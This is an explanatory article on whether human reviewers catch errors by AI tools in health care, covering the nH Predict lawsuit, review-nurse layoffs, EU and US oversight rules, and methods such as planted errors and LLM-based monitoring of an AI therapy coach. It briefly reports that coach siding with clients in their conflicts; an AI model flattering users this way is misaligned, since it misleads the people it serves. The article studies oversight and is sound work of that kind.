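In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

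Federal law has since blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but they can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract with patients, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court has to determine whether the company kept this promise when it used nH Predict.

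UnitedHealth says that physicians made every denial using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool only helps patients and staff plan care. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's that the lawsuit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The plaintiffs allege that the algorithm in effect replaced the physicians. A physician who signs whatever the algorithm suggests doesn't fully fit either description, so the outcome may depend on how much independent judgment the contract requires.

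In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the documents that could help resolve this. They include records on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, and on how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plaintiffs got at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. But UnitedHealth does not have to produce the algorithm's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about the pressure on reviewers than about how accurate the estimates were.

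The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show how much of the increase the algorithm caused, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff, procedures and coverage rules at the same time.

The case is moving slowly. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended UnitedHealth's deadline to April 29 after the company said it needed more time to collect nearly nine years of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to September 14. Certification would let the families represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth allegedly denied because of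 the tool.

By August, the two sides were also arguing over whether the plaintiffs could recover part of the premiums that patients paid. The plaintiffs argue that the insurance was worth less than promised. UnitedHealth sought to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised the defense months earlier. The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

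### The alleged 90% error rate

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals, and on average 1.8 of those succeed. Any number of the other 998 denials could be wrong. The table gives the possible range of wrong denials, assuming that every appeal was decided correctly. The second row uses a higher appeal rate of 12%, which HEALTH CARE un-covered gives for prior authorization denials across Medicare Advantage in 2023.

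| Share of denials appealed | Appeals per 1,000 denials | Overturned at 90% | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| 12% | 120 | 108 | 10.8% to 98.8% |

We can still learn something from the rate at which appeals succeed if we guess who appeals. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to. If half of all denials were wrong, patients with a wrong denial would have to be 9 times as likely to appeal as patients with a correct one to produce a 90% success rate. If only 10% were wrong, they would have to be 81 times as likely. A very low error rate is therefore hard to believe, but the share of denials that are wrong could be anywhere from a substantial minority to nearly all.

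Appeals are also an imperfect test of whether a denial was wrong. An insurer may reverse a denial because the nursing home has sent records that the first reviewer never had. Some patients with valid claims lose appeals. nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam would need 15 days in a nursing home for her broken leg, and she lost her first two appeals. A judge then ruled that UnitedHealthcare should pay in full for her stay of nearly three months, after the bill had reached almost $40,000. Because one patient can appeal several times, as the Bents did, the share of appeals that succeed is not the same as the share of patients who were wrongly denied.

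The 90% is better described as the failure rate of the whole review process, in the few cases that somebody challenged, than as the algorithm's error rate. Even a reliable figure for wrong denials would leave out the estimates that never led to a denial, many of which may have been accurate, and would include mistakes by the coordinators and physicians who handled the case.

Other data suggest that this process often failed in the cases people appealed. Federal investigators found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 97% of appealed denials for requests that naviHealth had processed, compared with about 95% for skilled nursing stays generally, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The small gap gives little reason to think naviHealth was unusually bad. To find the error rate among denials that nobody appealed, independent physicians would have to review a random sample of them.

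### Reviews that take a second

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. At that speed, a doctor could not read a patient's file, so she would have no information with which to challenge the software's decision, even if she faced no target or threat of discipline.

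Cigna has publicly disputed this account. It describes PxDx as a simple tool that matches billing codes for common, inexpensive tests and procedures, and says the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. naviHealth's denials, by contrast, could send a patient home. But a patient whose claim is denied through PxDx may still have to pay the bill, and may avoid a test the next time.

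Speed alone also doesn't show that the decisions were wrong. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have little to add. But then her signature adds no protection. Whether the denial is right depends on the rule and the diagnosis listed on the claim, and a one-second review can't catch a mistake in either.

Giving doctors more time would help with PxDx, but more time might not have helped at naviHealth. Coordinators there often met or phoned the patient, and in the cases they described to STAT, they knew enough to object but weren't free to act on what they knew. However, one coordinator, who had 27 patients and 40 in a busy week, said it was impossible to do everything properly.

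### Paying the reviewer's employer

Traditional Medicare has long required little prior authorization. In 2023, it reviewed fewer than 400,000 requests, about one for every hundred beneficiaries, while Medicare Advantage plans decided nearly 50 million, almost two per enrollee. In January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a program called WISeR, which covers selected services in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and a licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it.

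CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. Suppose the share is 10% and a doctor requests a procedure that costs $10,000. The company earns $1,000 if it refuses the request and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. The payment is the same whether or not the patient needed the procedure, unless someone challenges the refusal or an audit finds the mistake.

Unlike naviHealth's coordinators, the clinician may not have a personal target, but she works for a company that earns less when she overrules its software. Whether this incentive affects her decisions depends on how the company evaluates her and how many cases it expects her to finish. WISeR's savings can't show whether it does, because wrong refusals also save money. A more useful measure would be the share of proposed refusals that clinicians reject, together with an independent check of the ones they accept.

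### Montefiore's review nurses

At Montefiore, which has three hospital campuses in the Bronx, the reviewers worked for the hospital rather than an insurer. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses who lost their jobs, describes the work in a Bronx Times opinion piece, *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients*. When an insurer denied care, the nurses read the patient's chart, compared it with clinical criteria and wrote the argument for coverage.

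When the nurses returned from a 41-day strike in February 2026, they found they had to use software from Datavant that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. Shuler told Prism (2026) that she and her colleagues thought it was there to clear the backlog from the strike. But when the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it. On May 28, the hospital told all 12 nurses in the unit by letter that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, which would have been July 12. Shuler's article says the layoffs took effect on September 1.

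Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that Montefiore is replacing the nurses with AI and violating the contract they had just won by striking. According to Shuler, that contract includes language meant to keep AI from replacing nurses. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and says the software is a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* noted in July that no court had tested the claims.

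The two sides disagree on whether the software is AI. One of the nurses said in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) that managers had told them it wasn't, but Datavant's website calls the company's product an AI platform. It is also unclear who now does the nurses' work. The same nurse said managers had told staff that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer. That would replace the paperwork but not the argument for coverage. Shuler writes that two doctors and the software have taken over the work.

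Patients may do no worse. Software can prepare an appeal quickly, so a hospital might contest denials that its nurses never had time for. Montefiore also has a financial incentive to win appeals. But this incentive is weaker for a patient whose treatment brings in little money or whose case would take a doctor hours to argue. The nurses fear that the hospital will drop such complicated cases. Total revenue recovered would not reveal this, because a hospital could win many simple appeals and stop pursuing the difficult ones.

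### Removing reviewers and weakening them

Removing reviewers can do the same damage as weakening their work, but it is easier to notice. Suppose insurers wrongly deny 200 requests from a hospital's patients in a year, and its nurses get 120 of these denials reversed. If the hospital lays off the nurses and nothing takes over their work, all 200 denials stand. If it keeps the nurses but doubles their caseload, they might get only 60 reversed, leaving 140 in place. The layoffs do more harm in this example, but they also attract public attention. At Montefiore, the nurses got a letter, the union held a press conference and local politicians objected.

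An insurer that sets reviewers a narrow target can still truthfully say that a physician reviewed and signed every denial, which makes it easier to satisfy rules that require human review. Patients and regulators would need internal records to find out whether the physician could realistically have disagreed. Such records from naviHealth became public only because employees gave them to journalists.

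When either the hospital or the insurer removes reviewers, weak review by the other also becomes more harmful. A hospital nurse who contests a denial gives the patient a second chance if the insurer's reviewer followed a wrong estimate. Without that nurse, the patient or the treating doctor has to notice the mistake and find time to appeal.

### What the reviewers themselves experience

There seem to be no published figures on how often utilization reviewers who work with AI leave their jobs, how engaged they are, or how often they overrule the software. Researchers have surveyed thousands of physicians and bedside nurses about burnout, but the evidence on these reviewers is mostly individual accounts. Ross and Herman interviewed five former naviHealth employees for their July 2023 article and three for their November article. naviHealth now has about 2,300 clinicians.

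People who talk to journalists about a former employer may be unhappier than those who don't. But most of these employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and others may have kept quiet for the same reason. The internal documents are stronger evidence than the interviews because they confirm the 1% target regardless of how anyone felt about it, but they don't show how many people the company disciplined for missing it.

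The interviews suggest a kind of strain that burnout questionnaires might only partly capture. Lynch said she found it hard to look patients in the eye because they knew her visit meant their coverage was about to end. Another former employee described feeling like "part of this gear that's turning, that's grinding out savings". Both had become uncomfortable with what they were doing, which is different from being tired of paperwork. An AI tool that saved them time would not have solved this, and they might have had to handle the next denial sooner.

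If reviewers who object are also more likely to leave or lose their jobs, turnover could weaken checking even when the company replaces everyone who goes. Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers regularly challenge the software. In a year, 40% of them leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the newcomers are as willing to object as the original staff were. The share who challenge the software would fall from 30% to about 24%, even though no individual reviewer had become less willing to object. Reviewers would agree with the software more often, and a manager could mistake this for an improvement in the software. The personnel records that UnitedHealth has to produce might show whether something like this happened at naviHealth, if they become public.

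## What laws and standards assume about the human reviewer

Laws and standards on medical AI mostly require a qualified person to review the software's output, and some list the information that person must consider. They contain little about how long a review should take or whether the reviewer can safely disagree. None discussed here clearly requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors the reviewer catches. A hospital or insurer might therefore appear to comply even if its reviewer approves every output, its experienced staff have left, or its performance targets penalize disagreeing with the AI.

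### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer of an AI system and the organization that uses it, such as a hospital. Its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says these include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, tools that prioritize emergency patients, and tools that assess risks or set prices for health insurance. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably isn't high-risk. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that helps private insurers decide if care is necessary.

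The oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice misled physicians in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read per hour.

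The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is the fullest description of a reviewer in any of these laws, because it covers the power to act as well as knowledge. But the article leaves the hospital free to organize its own resources, and sets no minimum time or staffing level. The Act has no second-reviewer rule for diagnoses, but when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

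A reviewer who signs off on every AI output could easily go unnoticed under these rules. The hospital has to monitor the AI system and keep its logs for at least six months, and it might be able to see from them that nobody ever overrode the AI. But the Act doesn't require the hospital to look for this, and the logs would look the same if the AI were always right.

If experienced reviewers leave, the hospital must still assign competent people, so replacing those reviewers with untrained newcomers would break the rule. The violation could be difficult to prove. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says organizations often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. If a hospital filled every vacancy, its chart would look the same after half the team had left.

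The Act is probably most useful against targets that hospitals use to penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the software. A reviewer who risks her job by overriding the software arguably lacks the "authority" that the Act requires. However, a regulator would first have to find out about the target, and Article 26 doesn't require hospitals to report how they evaluate their staff.

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment that entered into force six days earlier. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and insurance pricing, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

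Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs a diagnostic system in 2027 may therefore never have to meet the oversight rules for it.

The amendment could also weaken the rules themselves, because it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for medical devices if device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission can't limit Article 26 in this way. The amendment also softened the general duty to train staff, which applies to scribes as well as high-risk systems. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

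### American rules on coverage decisions

In the United States, a Medicare Advantage plan must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS said in a February 2024 memo that plans may use algorithms to help with these decisions, but are responsible for making sure the algorithms follow the rules. An algorithm that determines coverage from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes would not comply. The memo also says that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending post-hospital care. Federal rules also require a physician or another professional with relevant expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

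These rules concern the reasons for a decision and the reviewer's qualifications, but not her working conditions. When a physician cites a patient's test results and ends coverage on the date the algorithm predicted, the file may look the same whether she reached that date independently or searched the chart for facts to support it. The rules also don't directly prohibit a target like naviHealth's, though a plan that ended a patient's care just to meet one would break them.

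California wrote similar principles into state law with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (SB 1120, 2024). Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

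SB 1120 gives regulators more ways to discover poor review than the federal rule does. The state can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its "performance, use, and outcomes" and revise it to improve its accuracy. An insurer that examined outcomes carefully might find that its reviewers had approved many wrong denials. But the requirement covers the software, so an insurer could test its accuracy without examining the reviewers.

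The law sets maximum times for a decision but no minimum. An insurer generally has five business days to decide a request after it receives the necessary information, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. A physician who decides 96 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of five minutes for each. She could meet every deadline at that pace, but the law doesn't specify whether five minutes is enough to consider everything it lists. If the queue grows, she may have to read faster to meet the deadlines.

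Some other states have since passed their own versions. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This is the most direct ban on signing whatever the software suggests, but it is hard to prove from a signature that the director judged independently. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part. It can be difficult to tell when a summary or suggested answer becomes part of the decision.

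State laws also don't protect everyone. Federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped most of naviHealth's patients even if they had lived in California. State insurance laws also generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Guidance for hospitals and clinicians

US hospitals that use AI for notes, messages or diagnosis have few comparable rules. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, train staff, monitor how well each tool works and report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals did not have to follow it to be accredited.

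The Joint Commission and CHAI focus more on the organization than on the individual reviewer. This focus makes sense if most failures come from poor software or management, but a hospital could monitor the quality of its AI scribe's drafts without checking whether physicians correct them. Training could help a team that has lost experienced members, though it may not replace what they knew about particular patients. Confidential reporting might reveal a harmful target if staff trust the reporting system.

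The 2025 guidance on ambient scribes from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care is more open about the reviewer's weaknesses. It warns that clinicians are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete, according to passages that Bala quotes. But it still holds clinicians responsible for the note's quality and accuracy, so it relies on them to catch errors despite this bias.

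The table compares how each instrument would deal with the three problems.

| Instrument | What it requires of the reviewer | Reviewer signs everything | Experienced staff have left | Target punishes disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from 2027–28) | Competence, training, authority | Logs might show it | Breach if replacements aren't competent | Probably a breach, but hard to discover |
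| Medicare Advantage rules | Relevant expertise, attention to the individual patient | Hard to tell from the files | Breach if replacements lack expertise | Not directly covered |
| California's SB 1120 | License, competence, attention to listed information | A review of outcomes might show it | Breach if replacements aren't competent | Not directly covered |
| Arizona's law | Independent medical judgment | A breach, but hard to prove | Not directly covered | Possibly a breach |
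| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Training | Depends on what the hospital monitors | Training might help | Staff could report it |
| Australian scribe guidance | Awareness of bias, responsibility for the note | Relies on the clinician | Relies on the clinician | Unlikely to come to light |

Several of these rules require the reviewer to be competent, which usually means having a license or relevant expertise. A newly hired physician has both, even if she doesn't know the patients or the software's usual mistakes. Losing experienced staff would therefore rarely violate these rules, although it could make checking worse.

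### Responsibility without control

Some researchers argue that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people often cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them.

Suppose an insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. Few regulators would let the software decide alone, so suppose the law requires a physician to review each denial. If physicians correct 10% of the wrong ones, 180 patients still lose care they should have received, but the insurer can now say that a doctor made every decision.

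Whether the requirement made things worse depends on how many requests physicians would have wrongly denied without the software. If they would also have wrongly denied 180, the requirement did no harm. If they would have wrongly denied 100, the promise of human review helped the insurer introduce a system that harms 80 more patients.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the example, the reviewers reduce the number of wrong denials by only a tenth, far less than a patient might expect from a rule that only physicians can deny care. Gaube and colleagues also stress that a person can intervene only if she recognizes the problem and has the power to act on it. Many coordinators at naviHealth said they recognized problems but lacked the power to act on them.

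The EU has partly anticipated Green's objection. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Osborne Clarke notes, adding a clinician's review doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk, so the developer still has to meet requirements such as those on data quality and technical documentation. In California, by contrast, an insurer can use the software's recommendation in a denial only if a clinician reviews it, although the state also regulates the software.

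A second objection is that reviewers get blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

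A physician could sign a note containing an instruction to take aspirin that the AI added by mistake, like the one at UC Davis, and the patient could then have a serious bleed. The physician's name would be on the note, even though the AI made the error and the hospital chose the software and booked 20 patients for that day. Bala tells physicians that the AI does not share their legal risk. He also blames schedules based on the assumption that the AI is right and productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice. The patient might also sue the hospital or the vendor, but courts have decided too few such cases to show how they would divide the blame.

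The objection applies less to rules that make the organization responsible. The EU makes hospitals responsible for choosing and supporting competent reviewers, and CMS holds insurers responsible for their use of algorithms. An insurer has much more reason to give its reviewers more time if a regulator can fine it for a wrong denial than if only the reviewer risks losing her license.

California does some of both. The insurer can be penalized, and for many of the plans that SB 1120 covers, a willful violation is a crime. But when an insurer denies a request, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. The provider can then argue the case with someone who can change the decision, but isn't told who set that person's targets.

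### Why a reviewer may still be worth having

Defenders of human review can argue that an imperfect reviewer is often better than none. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the faulty replies, but with no reviewer, all of those replies would have reached patients. A professional with a license to lose may also refuse an instruction that software would carry out. The case for imperfect reviewers is weaker if they introduce many errors, as they may have done when they edited diagnoses from Google's system.

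A legal requirement for human review can also help patients after a decision is made. The families suing UnitedHealth would have had more trouble objecting to an algorithm's role if the company's plan documents had not promised human decisions. Laws that require individual review may help in the same way. When a reviewer signs everything, patients get little protection at the time, but the law gives them grounds to demand the records later.

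SB 1120 contains one protection that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. If an insurer decides during treatment that care is no longer necessary, the care can't stop until the insurer has notified the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable plan for the patient. Unlike most of the other safeguards, this one takes effect before the patient loses care, and it requires the agreement of a second professional who doesn't work to the insurer's targets.

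Appeals are another safeguard, and judges eventually ordered insurers to pay for Frances Walter's and Dolores Millam's care. But few patients appeal. Word & Brown's *New California Law Prohibits Using AI As Basis To Deny Health Insurance* reports that state senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, cited KFF figures showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. A successful appeal can help other patients only if it leads the insurer to change its practice.

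Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". This criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean reviewers are useless. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. In health care, a similar rule would require a hospital or insurer to show that its reviewers catch errors, not just that it employs them. This would be more demanding than any requirement in the table. It could also delay useful software, so a sensible regulator might reserve it for decisions where a mistake could seriously harm a patient.

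### The Mayo Clinic lawsuit

Human oversight also depends on people who watch over AI projects as a whole, and they too may find it risky to object. In July 2026, Traci Tamiko Eto, a former director of research operations at the Mayo Clinic, sued the hospital system in federal court in Minnesota. She had joined in December 2023 and led its efforts to comply with AI safeguards. She alleges that Mayo retaliated against her and eventually dismissed her for raising concerns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation*.

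Eto says she first questioned in early 2024 whether Mayo had properly reviewed how it removed identifying details from patient data. According to her complaint, a supervisor didn't dispute the concern, but said another review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. She also alleges that a colleague approved a high-risk experimental device for heart surgery before the hospital's research ethics board had reviewed the procedure. The complaint says the team behind MAYA, a digital assistant, misrepresented results and deleted unfavorable ones. It also says whistleblowers raised similar concerns in ten separate reports, including that researchers were trying to disguise a 67% error rate (MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026)).

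Nobody has tested these claims in court. Neither news report explains what counted as an error in the 67% figure, so the figure can't be compared with the error rates of scribes or diagnostic tools. Mayo declined to comment on the lawsuit, but told both outlets that it is committed to developing and using AI responsibly and that its research follows applicable laws and regulations.

Eto filed an internal report with Mayo's legal department in February 2025. She alleges that Mayo then excluded her from projects, took away her authority over staff, told her she was a "poor cultural fit" and put her on a performance plan. An engineering director allegedly warned her that her supervisor wanted to get rid of her as soon as possible. In September 2025, Mayo told her it was eliminating her position as part of a restructuring. She says she applied for 15 other jobs there and got one interview. Mayo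 may have had reasons unrelated to her reports, and the court will have to decide whether it did.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who monitor a system over time or enforce the rules. Eto belonged to the last group, unlike a nurse who checks one patient's discharge date. If her account is accurate, a hospital could have a compliance lead, a review board and written procedures, and still push out the person who insisted on using them. An accreditor who looked only at the organization's structure might see nothing wrong.

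None of the laws Eto relies on was written for AI. She is suing under the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government, and under laws on disability and medical leave. K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (December 2025) described federal bills that would make it illegal to retaliate against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, including those that put patients at risk. Such a law might help someone in Eto's position, but it might not help an insurance reviewer who keeps approving more days than the software predicts, because she is disagreeing about individual patients and may never have reported a violation.

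## Ways to measure and sustain careful checking

Hospitals and insurers can measure how many AI errors their reviewers catch by planting known errors, much as airports test baggage screeners, or by having other clinicians recheck a random sample. Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods measure performance, and there is less evidence that they improve checking. Staff can also come to see them as surveillance and leave.

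### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people find it harder to spot things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who notice too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

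A hospital could do something similar with AI drafts:

1. A panel of clinicians writes realistic errors, including omissions.
2. The software inserts them at random into a small share of drafts.
3. After the clinician signs, the software holds the draft back, tells her whether she caught the error, and restores the correct text before the note or message goes anywhere.
4. The hospital counts the planted errors that staff caught and the correct passages that they wrongly changed.

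Step 4 needs the second count because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. For the same reason, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes: stopping a threat, missing a threat, clearing a harmless bag, and wrongly stopping a harmless bag.

Suppose a clinic plants 100 errors and its staff catch 70. The detection rate is 70%, and a standard formula gives the 95% interval:

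**interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96. The resulting range is about 60% to 78%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a clinic that catches most errors from one that catches only a third. The uncertainty is somewhat greater if some clinicians are much better at catching errors than others.

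If a clinician catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 40% to 89%. A hospital that retrained everyone who caught five or fewer would, by chance, retrain 15% of clinicians whose true rate is 70% and miss 38% of those whose true rate is 50%. Estimating one clinician's rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 80 planted errors. At 20 drafts a day, with one planted error per 50 drafts, that would take 200 working days, and the vendor may have changed the software by then.

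Planted errors also have to be realistic. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying openly on a small purse. Screeners at this airport noticed 88% of the projected threats, but they would probably notice a smaller share of real ones, because unrealistic images are easier to spot. Screeners who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on certification tests, so the method can at least be used to compare screeners. The study did not test whether the method leads screeners to find more real threats.

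Creating realistic medical errors to test clinicians' checking seems feasible. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, assessed errors that AI models had inserted into answers to health questions. They judged that 80.3% of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers of the same error agreed only 69.2% of the time, but reviewers agreed strongly on wrong doses, so a hospital might start with those.

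A test made up only of wrong doses would overstate how well staff catch errors, because it leaves out omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Clinicians may differ from AI systems in what they miss, but they also have trouble noticing omissions.

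Planting errors is easiest where reviewers know a patient only from the file. An insurer, for example, could send its nurses fictional cases. A doctor would notice a note about a visit that never happened, so a hospital would have to put the error in a real patient's draft note. A software fault could then leave that error in the patient's record. A separate test on old cases would be safer, but people check more carefully when they know they're being tested.

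Staff might welcome the feedback, since clinicians seldom learn which errors they missed. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research linking feedback to motivation and expect screeners to take the feedback more seriously when the images look real. Some doctors may still resent an employer that deliberately puts false statements in their notes.

### Second review of a random sample

To measure how well staff catch the AI's errors, a hospital can draw signed notes at random, including those that nobody edited. Two clinicians who don't know who signed each note compare the AI draft with the recording and the patient's chart, and independently list the draft's errors. A third clinician settles disagreements. The reviewers then check how many of the errors are still in the signed version. In the UC Davis pilot by Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, physicians assessed drafts of their own visits.

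This method relies on errors that occur naturally, so reviewers must read many notes to find enough of them. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the UC Davis pilot, reviewers need to read about 1,900 notes to find 100 such drafts. At ten minutes per note for each of two reviewers, that takes more than 600 hours. A hospital might therefore use a smaller random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and planted errors to estimate how often staff notice errors.

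The results also depend on what reviewers count as an error. *One note in three* (2026) compares earlier audits of AI scribes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. None of the audits reported how much its review standard affected the count, so the difference could come from the scribes or from the reviewers. A hospital that wants to track its detection rate over time should keep the same written standard and have reviewers regularly rescore some old notes.

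A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of cancers go undetected, but if the radiologist also misses half of the cancers the AI misses, 5% do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes measuring this overlap by comparing clinicians' and AI systems' errors on the same cases. The proposal is conceptual so far. A hospital would need to know the correct answer for each case and repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updated the software.

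Random review is probably easier on staff than planted errors, because nobody tries to trick them and the hospital can report results for a whole team. But the feedback arrives weeks later, when a doctor may not remember the visit.

### Reviewing a fraction of 350,000 conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers clients an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over ten months. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken clinicians about 29,000 hours.

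A separate language model checks each message for signs of danger as it arrives. If necessary, it pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians read safety events first, then sample unusually long or low-scoring conversations at a higher rate than others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

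This approach found faults that the company could fix. For example, the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The coach also tended to side with clients in their conflicts with other people, but it did this less when the company reduced how much earlier conversation it could draw on.

Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. This makes their reading time more productive, but doesn't show that the software found most of the poor conversations. If it flags a share f of all conversations, then:

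**share of poor conversations flagged = 4f ÷ (4f + 1 − f)**

When the software flags 5% of conversations, it catches only 17% of the poor ones. When it flags 20%, it catches half. The company therefore needs the random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many poor ones the software missed. All five authors work for Grow Therapy, advise it or collaborate with it.

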